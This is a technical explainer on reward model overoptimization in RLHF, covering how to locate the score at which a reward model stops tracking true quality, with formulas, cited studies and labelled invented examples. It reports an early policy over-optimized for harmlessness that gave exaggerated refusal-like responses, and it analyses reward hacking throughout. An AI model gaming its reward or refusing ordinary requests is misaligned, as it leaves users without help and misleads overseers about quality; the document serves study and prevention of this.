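# Finding the score at which a component reward model stops tracking true quality

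## What a proxy point is and why each reward model has its own

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Asking a person to judge every response during training would be slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, and training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. The score only approximates what people think, and past some level, raising it further stops improving the responses or makes them worse. The proxy point is the average score at which this happens. Developers who train on several reward models at once, for example one each for helpfulness, factuality and safety, have to find a proxy point for each.

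### Learning a score from comparisons

People are more consistent at comparing than at grading, so the raw material is usually a set of pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a labeller preferred. The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to a difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

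Here r(A) is the reward model's score for response A. When the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

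Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. To make reward models comparable, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each one so that the untrained policy's average score was zero. A proxy point therefore applies to only one reward model and has to be measured again for any other, even a retrained copy of the same one.

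### Training against the score

The policy is the language model being trained. In each round it writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Experiments on proxy points usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy so that a few lucky samples don't change it abruptly.

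To say how far the policy has moved in total, researchers use the KL divergence between the current policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = average over responses y from π of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and one nat when the policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as likely as they were under the starting model. Many developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so that a slightly higher score doesn't make up for writing text that the starting model would hardly ever produce.

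Best-of-n sampling applies pressure to the score with no training at all. The starting model draws n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its divergence from the starting policy is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

which gives 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not, as earlier work had assumed, an exact value. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, equally likely. Its true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to draw the same response twice, which is the normal situation with long free-form text.

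Overoptimization occurs when either method raises the score past the proxy point and true quality falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the usual explanation, that strong optimization moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new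 examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may get high scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer track true quality.

### What "stops tracking quality" can mean

Researchers report at least three different findings under this description, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

The proxy point is the average score at which a policy's average true quality peaks during optimization, when quality then falls while the score keeps climbing. One can find it by recording the average score and average true quality of responses from successive snapshots of the policy. This is the meaning that matters for setting a training target, because it concerns how whole policies change under more optimization pressure. The term comes from *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023).

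*Expected quality flattens.* When we group a large pool of individual responses by score, the average quality of each group may stop rising above some score. A shallow slope is not enough to show this. Gao and colleagues show that if the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise are normally distributed, then expected quality rises linearly with the score, with slope Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, each extra point of score adds half a point of quality on average, however high the score already is. A relationship found among the starting policy's responses also need not hold among those of a policy that has been optimized for high scores over thousands of steps.

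*Pairwise accuracy falls.* Pairwise accuracy is how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that accuracy drops when both responses score above a threshold, and drops further as the threshold rises. The paper gives three reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The last would lower accuracy even for a reward model with no systematic flaw. Accuracy can also fall during a training run. *D2PO* (2024) compared a fixed reward model's choices with those of a gold reward, a scoring function that stands in for the truth, on pairs of responses from the current policy. In most settings accuracy fell as training went on, at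 some points to about 50%.

These turning points can lie well apart, as a simple case from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, makes clear. Suppose the starting policy's responses are spread evenly over a quality scale from 0 to 1. The reward model's score equals the quality, except that it ranks the best tenth in reverse: a response of quality 0.90 scores almost 1.00, and a perfect response scores 0.90. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means more optimization. Working the case through gives these results:

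| Meaning of "stops tracking quality" | Score at which it happens |
|---|---|
| Expected quality given the score starts to fall | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses reaches 50% | average of 0.92 |
| Average quality peaks (the proxy point) | average of 0.96 |

Accuracy starts at 99% because the reward model misranks only pairs in which both responses come from the top tenth. Average quality peaks at 0.925, at about 2.3 nats, when nearly all the policy's responses are in that top tenth and accuracy has fallen to 13%. Quality rises until then because training reduces the remaining poor responses, which outweighs the effect of misranking the best ones. After the peak, average quality falls back towards 0.90. A developer who stopped training when accuracy reached chance would have stopped before average quality peaked.

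Conversely, Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model that ranks only the top tenth of responses correctly, and misgrades the rest, still brings the policy close to the best achievable win rate at moderate KL. Accuracy over all responses, whether good or poor, is therefore weak evidence about where the proxy point lies.

### Why one stopping step does not suit several reward models

A single score has to summarize everything people care about in a response. Many developers instead train separate component reward models and add up their scores with fixed weights to get a composite reward. Moskovitz and colleagues note that this lets a developer see in more detail what the policy is doing, and retrain or replace one component without touching the others. However, somebody has to choose the weights, and the best weights depend on how long training will last. Components may also conflict,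 since a safety reward can favour refusing a request that a helpfulness reward would favour answering.

A developer training on one reward model can deal with overoptimization by measuring quality periodically and stopping when it declines. When there are several reward models, they may reach their proxy points at different times. The following invented numbers illustrate this with six checkpoints from one training run on two reward models, where human judges rate helpfulness and safety separately from 0 to 10.

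| Checkpoint (invented data) | Helpfulness score | Human-judged helpfulness | Safety score | Human-judged safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 1.6 | **7.5** |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | **7.0** | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

Both scores rise throughout the run. Judged safety peaks at checkpoint 2, where the safety score is 1.6, and judged helpfulness peaks at checkpoint 4, where the helpfulness score is 1.9. Stopping at checkpoint 2 gives up 0.8 points of helpfulness, and stopping at checkpoint 4 gives up 1.1 points of safety. Checkpoint 3 has the best average of the two ratings, but neither rating is at its peak there. The developer would like a policy with a helpfulness score of 1.9 and a safety score of 1.6, but this run never produces one. Even that policy might not earn both peak ratings,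 because the components can interact.

The example relies on separate ratings for each aspect. If the judges gave only one overall rating, that rating would have a single peak in each run, and both components would appear to reach their proxy points at the same checkpoint. Distinguishing the two proxy points would then take several runs that optimize the components to different degrees.

Something like this happened in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Early policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. When the researchers separated the scores by type of prompt, the policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. They concluded that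 they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness in the same run. They attributed this to refusals being easy to learn and enough to score well on harmful requests, whereas being helpful takes more skill. The scores and the policies' behaviour are less direct evidence than two measured quality curves, but the pattern matches the one in the table.

### Training to a threshold

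Constrained training replaces the common stopping step with a separate target for each component. In the form that Moskovitz and colleagues use, the problem is

maximize v₀ subject to vᵢ ≥ θᵢ for each component i

where vᵢ is the policy's average score from component i, θᵢ is the constraint threshold for that component, and v₀ is the average of some further reward. They mostly take v₀ to be the negative of the KL divergence, so that the policy stays as close as it can to the starting model while still reaching every threshold. A developer can also write vᵢ ≤ θᵢ, to cap a score, or vᵢ = θᵢ, to hold it in place.

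The usual way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraints into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = v₀ + Σ μᵢ (vᵢ − θᵢ), with each μᵢ ≥ 0

Each μᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier and acts as the weight on component i. The policy changes to make L larger while the multipliers change to make it smaller, which in the simplest version means that after each round

μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ))

with η a small step size. Take a helpfulness threshold of 1.9 and a step size of 0.5. While the policy's helpfulness score is 1.1, the shortfall is 0.8 and the weight on helpfulness goes up by 0.4. At a score of 1.5 it goes up by another 0.2. The weight keeps growing for as long as the constraint is violated, and training attends more and more to helpfulness until the score reaches 1.9. If the score overshoots to 2.2, the weight comes down by 0.15.

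The type of constraint determines what happens after that. Under ≥, the weight can fall to zero, but nothing pushes the score back down, so training on another component may carry it past the threshold. Under ≤, the multiplier acts as a penalty that grows while the score is too high. Under =, the multiplier can be positive or negative, so the same component can switch from reward to penalty when its score overshoots. The multipliers can fluctuate widely in practice, so Moskovitz and colleagues squash them to between 0 and 1 for inequalities and between −1 and 1 for equalities. They also note that many PPO implementations already contain one such multiplier, which raises the weight of the KL penalty when the divergence exceeds a target and lowers it otherwise.

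The update compares vᵢ with θᵢ and does not measure true quality. In the invented example, an equality constraint of 1.6 on the safety score would aim for the point where judges rated safety 7.5. If the developer misjudged the proxy point and entered 2.5, the same procedure would push the score up to 2.5 and hold it there, where judges rated safety 6.4.

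## Theory: when a turning point exists and whether it is the only one

A reward model can be wrong about every response and still have no proxy point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error, such as scoring every response 5 points too high, leaves the ranking correct, so best-of-n sampling cannot make quality decline. Quality starts to decline only if the errors favour worse responses somewhere along the path that optimization takes.

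### When the errors are only noise

The simplest random error is noise that is independent of quality. In the normally distributed case that Gao and colleagues worked out, the slope of expected quality against the score is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). This slope is always positive, so more noise makes expected quality rise more slowly with the score but never makes it fall.

Gao and colleagues extend the formula to noise that stays within a fixed bound, where it is an approximation that becomes exact as the bound shrinks. How small the noise has to be follows from a more general formula, which holds for normally distributed quality and independent noise of any shape:

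slope of expected quality at score s = 1 − Var(noise | score s) / Var(quality)

Noise that stays within δ of its average has a variance of at most δ². Expected quality therefore rises everywhere if δ is smaller than the standard deviation of quality.

Gao and colleagues found that gold scores did fall under heavy optimization. They concluded that either the noise violated these assumptions or something else caused the drop, which they attributed mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Errors on such responses are not independent noise, because they grow as the policy moves in a particular direction.

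Independent noise can also make true quality fall as the score rises, if the noise comes in large jumps. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model scores it perfectly except that it adds 10 points to a random 1% of responses.

| n (invented example) | Average quality of the best-of-n response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.09 |
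| 200 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 |

Quality rises, falls and then rises again as the number of candidates grows. With 25 candidates, there is usually no bonus response among them, and the best candidate is selected. With 200, there are typically one to three bonus responses, and one of them is selected almost regardless of its quality. With 1,000, there are about ten, and the best of those is selected.

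Heavier tails in the error rule out the recovery. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a result about the average quality of responses that score above a cut-off. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, this average returns to the starting policy's average as the cut-off rises, so any earlier improvement is lost. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. A KL penalty does not prevent the loss in the heavy-tailed case, because a policy can get an enormous average score by making extreme responses very slightly more likely, which barely increases the divergence.

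El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether over-optimizing the measure is merely useless or harmful. In the harmful case, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the expected value of the goal among top-scoring cases falls as optimization continues.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the results were near-normal for a smaller Pythia model and ambiguous for Starling. A direct search for high-scoring gibberish found no sequence that would be useful to exploit. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by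 less than 0.03. This is decent evidence against the heavy-tailed scenario for models of that kind. But the tail of the score is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

When errors depend on quality, true quality can fall at high scores even if the distributions are normal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that, for problems whose answers are either right or wrong, quality can decline when the scores of wrong answers vary more. In an invented example, half of a model's answers are correct. Scores for correct answers average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for incorrect answers average 0, with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 1.3 then has a 70% chance of being correct, but an answer that scores 4 has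 only a 14% chance. The reward model gives correct answers higher scores on average, but most of the highest-scoring answers are wrong.

### Solving for the turning point in best-of-n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) reduces finding the peak to solving an equation. It defines the hacking threshold as the setting of a sampling method beyond which true reward falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n, the setting is n, and the proxy score at the turning point is the average score of the responses selected at the threshold n.

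They replace each score by its percentile u, which is the share of the starting model's responses that score lower. Let r(u) be the average true quality of responses at percentile u. All n candidates fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ and the average true quality of best-of-n is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Everything about the reward model's errors is in r, and everything about the amount of optimization is in n. At a turning point the derivative with respect to n is zero, which gives the condition

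∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor (1 + n log u) is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. For n = 10, the sign changes at about the 90th percentile. Increasing n slightly shifts weight from the percentiles below that point to those above it, and the condition holds when this shift leaves quality unchanged.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, which peaks at the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. Solving the equation by hand for this case gives n = √156, or about 12.5. Average true quality is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for n = 12 or 13, and 0.32 for n = 80.

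For real models r has no neat formula, so they estimate it from data. Their procedure, HedgeTune, works as follows:

1. Collect a set of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles by ranking them.
3. Replace the integral in the condition by a sum over these responses.
4. Find the n at which the sum is zero, by bisection or Newton's method, and round it to a whole number.

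The same procedure tunes two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks among the candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ·score), so a small λ makes the choice less greedy. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates. When scores are percentiles, its trade-off between score and divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimum, which ideal KL-penalized training would achieve. It can therefore imitate such training at different strengths without the compute needed to train a model.

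Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method in an artificial setting. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a Pythia model, treated a reward model's scores as the true reward, and built faulty proxies by reversing the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of responses. True reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, and HedgeTune located the peak. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50.

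In a more realistic test, the gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter Pythia reward models as proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences labeled by AlpacaRM, with 0% or 25% of the labels corrupted, and repeated every run with four random seeds. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Corrupted labels and smaller training sets both worsened overoptimization. With some proxies, true reward fell from the first extra sample, so n = 1 was best. With others, true reward declined or stayed flat up to fairly large n and then rose suddenly. The paper calls this pattern "reward grokking" and does not explain it.

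### Whether there is only one

Step 4 of HedgeTune assumes that there is one solution to find. Khalaf and colleagues support this with a theorem: for any bounded, non-negative true reward, f(n) either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. *Whether or Where?* (2026), which builds on their set-up, also describes it as a study of single-peaked hacking. The theorem is false as stated. Consider

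r(u) = 0.3432u − 0.6251u² + 0.3333u³

This is never negative and never exceeds 0.06 for u between 0 and 1. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so f(n) takes a line of arithmetic:

| n | Average true quality f(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0466 |
| 2 | 0.0496 |
| 4 | 0.0483 |
| 8 | 0.0474 |
| 20 | 0.0484 |
| 50 | 0.0498 |

The average peaks at n = 2, falls to a trough at n = 8, and then keeps rising towards 0.0514. The dip is small and would be hard to detect in noisy data, but the example with the random bonus of 10 points has the same shape and a much deeper dip. Its quality scale is unbounded, but cutting it off at, say, ±5 would barely change the numbers.

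The proof misapplies Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem, a result from the theory of total positivity. Roughly, if a fixed function of u changes sign once, its average under best-of-n changes sign at most once as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues apply this to r(u) multiplied by (1/n + log u), which changes sign only once for each n. But that function is different for every n, so the theorem doesn't apply. The paper's test for which shape to expect also fails. It uses only the slope of r at the two ends, and in the counterexample both slopes are positive, so the test would predict steady improvement.

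Integration by parts repairs the argument. It moves the derivative onto r:

f(n) = r(1) − ∫₀¹ r′(u) · uⁿ du

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du

Now n appears only in uⁿ. Suppose that r has a single peak, at percentile c. Dividing by cⁿ does not affect the sign:

f′(n) / cⁿ = ∫₀¹ r′(u) · (−log u) · (u/c)ⁿ du

As n grows, (u/c)ⁿ shrinks for u below c, where r′ is positive, and grows for u above c, where r′ is negative. The right-hand side can therefore only decrease, so it crosses zero at most once, from positive to negative. So if r has one peak, quality under best-of-n either has one peak too or falls from the first extra sample. In general, applying Karlin's theorem to the fixed function r′(u)·(−log u) shows that f has no more turning points than r. In the counterexample, f has the maximum number this allows. There, r has a peak at the 41st percentile and a trough at the 84th, and f also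 has one peak and one trough.

A similar rule holds for KL-penalized training on any single prompt, if training reaches its optimum. If expected quality as a function of the score has one peak, the policy's average quality has at most one peak as the penalty weakens. Real PPO runs may deviate from the optimal policy at each penalty strength.

A single peak in r is a reasonable assumption for a reward model that is reliable up to some level and misleading above it, as in the reversed-top experiments, but not for one with several separate weaknesses that come into play at different scores. With many prompts, best-of-n depends on r averaged over all of them, and this average can have several peaks even when each prompt has only one. The gold score on a single prompt can also vary erratically with n. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues report that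 best-of-n chose "A sponge" at n = 10 (gold score 0.48), an answer about tornadoes at n = 100 (−0.34), and one about potholes at n = 30,000 (0.55). These are single draws, not averages, but a developer who looked at only a few prompts could easily see several peaks. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to averages over many prompts have one peak by construction.

In the counterexample, HedgeTune's root-finder would return 2 if started between n = 1 and n = 5, and 8 if started between 5 and 20, which is worse than any nearby n. Since the developer already has true scores for the whole set of responses, they can avoid this problem by calculating f(n) for every n under consideration and choosing the n with the largest value. This takes almost no compute and requires no assumption about the number of peaks.

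### A stopping rule from geometry

Best-of-n only selects among responses that the starting model already gives. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when training changes the policy itself. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction that increases average reward fastest.

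A language model with one prompt and three possible responses is enough to see the mechanism. These numbers are invented:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| True quality | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle. Training starts in the middle, with a probability of one third for each response. The steepest way to raise the average score is to move probability from A to B and C in a ratio of one to two. This continues until the probabilities are 0 for A, 4/9 for B and 5/9 for C. By then the average score has risen from 0 to 1.56, and average quality from 1.67 to 2.44. The policy is now at an edge of the triangle, where the only way to raise the score further is to move probability from B to C. Doing so raises the average score to 2 but lowers average quality to 2.00, so the proxy point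 is 1.56, the score at which the policy reaches the edge.

In the interior, following the proxy arrow improves true quality whenever the two arrows are less than 90° apart. At a boundary the path has to bend, and quality can fall if the angle between the arrows is larger than the angle between the proxy arrow and the perpendicular to that boundary. In the example, these angles are 30° and 10.9°, so quality can fall. Karwowski and colleagues show that the path of steepest ascent gains less proxy reward per unit of distance with each further boundary it meets, which makes a decline in true reward more likely the longer optimization continues.

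Their stopping rule is based on this slowdown. The developer supplies θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training as soon as

(gain in average proxy score) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy arrow)

Until that point, every true reward within θ of the proxy has been rising. After it, at least one of them would fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, among the policies along the path, this one has the best worst-case true reward, provided the gain per unit of distance keeps decreasing. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round for continuing. The formal statement is correct.)

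In the three-response example, the proxy arrow has length 3.74. With θ = 30° the threshold is 1.87. Moving along the edge gains only 0.71 per unit of distance, so the rule stops training at the edge, which is exactly where quality peaks. A developer too confident in the reward model who entered 10° would get a threshold of 0.65. Training would then continue, and quality would fall to 2.00, the same as with no rule.

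Too large a bound is safe but can stop training too early. Suppose people actually prefer C to B, so that B has quality 2 and C has quality 3. The true angle is then only 8°, so 30° is still a valid bound. The rule stops at the edge as before, where average quality is 2.56, but further training would have raised it to 3.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as navigating a grid or avoiding a cliff, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then declined in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, but never declined when they used the rule with the correct angle. However, using the rule lost a lot of true reward on average, from about 10% in randomly generated environments to about 44% in the cliff tasks. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated the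 rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how often language model training overshoots.

The rule is hard to apply to a language model because it requires distances between policies measured over all possible actions, and free-form text allows an astronomical number of responses. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating these distances from samples, but expect this to take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The rule also requires a value for θ, and if the value used is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

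The geometry does not guarantee a single peak either. Suppose four responses have proxy scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and true qualities of 0, 3, 1 and 2. Under steepest ascent on the proxy score, average true quality rises from 1.50 to 1.83, falls to 1.67 and then rises to 2.00. Stopping at the first decline would miss the best policy on this path.

### What has to come from labels

Proxy scores alone cannot determine r. One group of judges might consider the top-scoring 5% of responses the best, and another might consider them the worst. The reward model's scores would be identical in both cases, but quality would rise with score throughout for the first group and turn down at the top for the second. Any method that uses only scores must therefore assume something about how they relate to quality.

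*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, for example, derives a criterion for when to stop sampling that uses only reward scores. The criterion is designed for cases where correct and incorrect answers form two distinguishable groups of scores. The paper leaves open what to do when the groups can't be distinguished or when incorrect answers have the higher average. A developer can check whether there are two groups by looking at the scores, but needs some known answers to check which group has the higher average. Karwowski and colleagues similarly propose estimating the angle θ from the amount of training data or, more directly, from expert judgments of true reward.

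The other methods explicitly use labels. HedgeTune needs a set of responses with true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for routine use. *Whether or Where?* estimates quality at each score rank from a labelled audit set. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends HedgeTune to work with a small number of calibration samples, because developers usually cannot query the true reward as often as they like.

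According to the formulas, labels are most useful at high scores. At n = 50, about 64% of the selected responses come from the top 2% of scores. If a developer labels 1,000 responses at random, only about 20 will be in that range, and the estimate of f(50) will depend mostly on those 20. Labeling more high-scoring responses, and weighting them to correct for the oversampling, gives a better estimate.

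Even a well-chosen set contains only responses that the starting model wrote. Reinforcement learning can raise the average score to levels that almost none of those responses reach, so their labels provide almost no information about quality at those levels. To find a proxy point there, a developer has to train policies that reach those scores and have their responses judged.

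## Sweeps of one reward model against a gold model

Measuring response quality as policies are trained to higher and higher scores takes a very large number of judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided asking people for them by treating a fixed reward model, the gold model, as the measure of true quality. The gold model labels the comparisons that train a smaller reward model, the proxy, and later scores the responses of every policy trained against that proxy. Gold scores need no human judges, so researchers can measure quality at as many points as they like.

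### How to run a sweep

1. Choose a gold model and leave it unchanged throughout. It should be more capable than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, used a gold model with 8 billion parameters for proxies of 1 and 1.5 billion, but switched to GPT-4.1 Nano for proxies of about 3 billion.
2. Draw pairs of responses to the same prompts from the starting policy and label each pair with the gold model. The simplest rule marks the response with the higher gold score as preferred.
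3. Train the proxy on these labels in the same way as on human ones.
4. Optimize against the proxy by increasing amounts, using either best-of-n with larger and larger n or reinforcement learning with regular checkpoints.
5. At each setting, score responses to held-out prompts with both models and average the results.
6. Find the setting with the highest average gold score. The average proxy score at that setting is the proxy point.

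A researcher can estimate the average gold score of best-of-n for every n up to N from one set of N responses per prompt. The researcher ranks the responses to a prompt by proxy score. The response ranked i-th from the bottom has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n responses with probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities and adding them gives the average for that prompt. Large values of n still take a lot of compute. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

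A sweep can also end too early. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained policies on a reward equal to the number of words divided by 100, and scored them with a 34-billion-parameter gold model every 500 PPO steps. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the responses kept getting longer. An earlier study, which trained for at most 400 steps, had found that rewarding length alone worked well. Kim and Seo think the shorter training explains the difference.

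### The first systematic sweeps

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimized the policy, a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 series, with best-of-n and with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas describe the gain R in average gold score over the starting policy, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

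Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how much quality improves at first, and β how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. Both have to be fitted separately for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is good evidence for it, at least in this setting. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried. It can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

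Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and later peaks. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes and β fell as the proxy grew.

Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above a minimum of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

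Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

### Where the fitted curves peak

At the peak of the best-of-n curve, the derivative is zero:

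α − 2βd = 0, so d* = α/(2β) and R(d*) = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the same step gives

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or n ≈ 147:

| d | KL (nats) | n | Gain in gold score |
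|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 1.6 | 2.56 | 34 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 2.4 | 5.76 | 862 | 0.96 |
| 3.0 | 9.00 | 22,025 | 0.75 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Substituting d = (1 + x)d* into the formula gives a gain of (1 − x²) times the peak gain, so a d that is 20% above or below d* loses only 4% of the gain. In the example, any n between 34 and 862 keeps at least 96% of the peak gain. The reinforcement learning curve is even flatter, with a loss of about x²/2.

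This means small errors do little harm, but it also makes the peak hard to locate. If the gold measurements are only accurate to within 4% of the gain, they can't distinguish the peak from points where d is 20% smaller or larger. Proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to d, so an estimate of the proxy score at the peak has a similar uncertainty.

In reinforcement learning, the peak's position is very sensitive to β because β appears in the exponent. With α = 0.6 (also invented), a β of 0.25 puts the peak at 16 nats and a β of 0.20 puts it at 55 nats. A sweep of a small reward model therefore predicts poorly where a larger one will peak, even if both learned from the same comparisons.

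### From a distance to a score

A constraint threshold is a proxy score, which neither formula gives, so converting d* into a threshold would take a third formula for the proxy score at each distance. Gao and colleagues tried to find one but couldn't get a satisfactory fit. In best-of-n, the proxy score curves slightly with distance, so a straight line fits poorly. For both methods, their fits underestimated the proxy score at larger distances.

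The developer therefore has to read the threshold from the data. Suppose the fitted gold curve peaks at d = 2.0, and the nearest measured proxy scores are 1.30 at d = 1.9 and 1.42 at d = 2.1. Interpolating between them gives a threshold of 1.36.

This threshold applies only to the optimization method that produced the data. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the KL divergence at which gold score peaks under one method can't be used for the other. The two methods looked more alike, though not identical, when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n, but then reached a higher gold peak. A best-of-n sweep can therefore give only a rough threshold for reinforcement learning.

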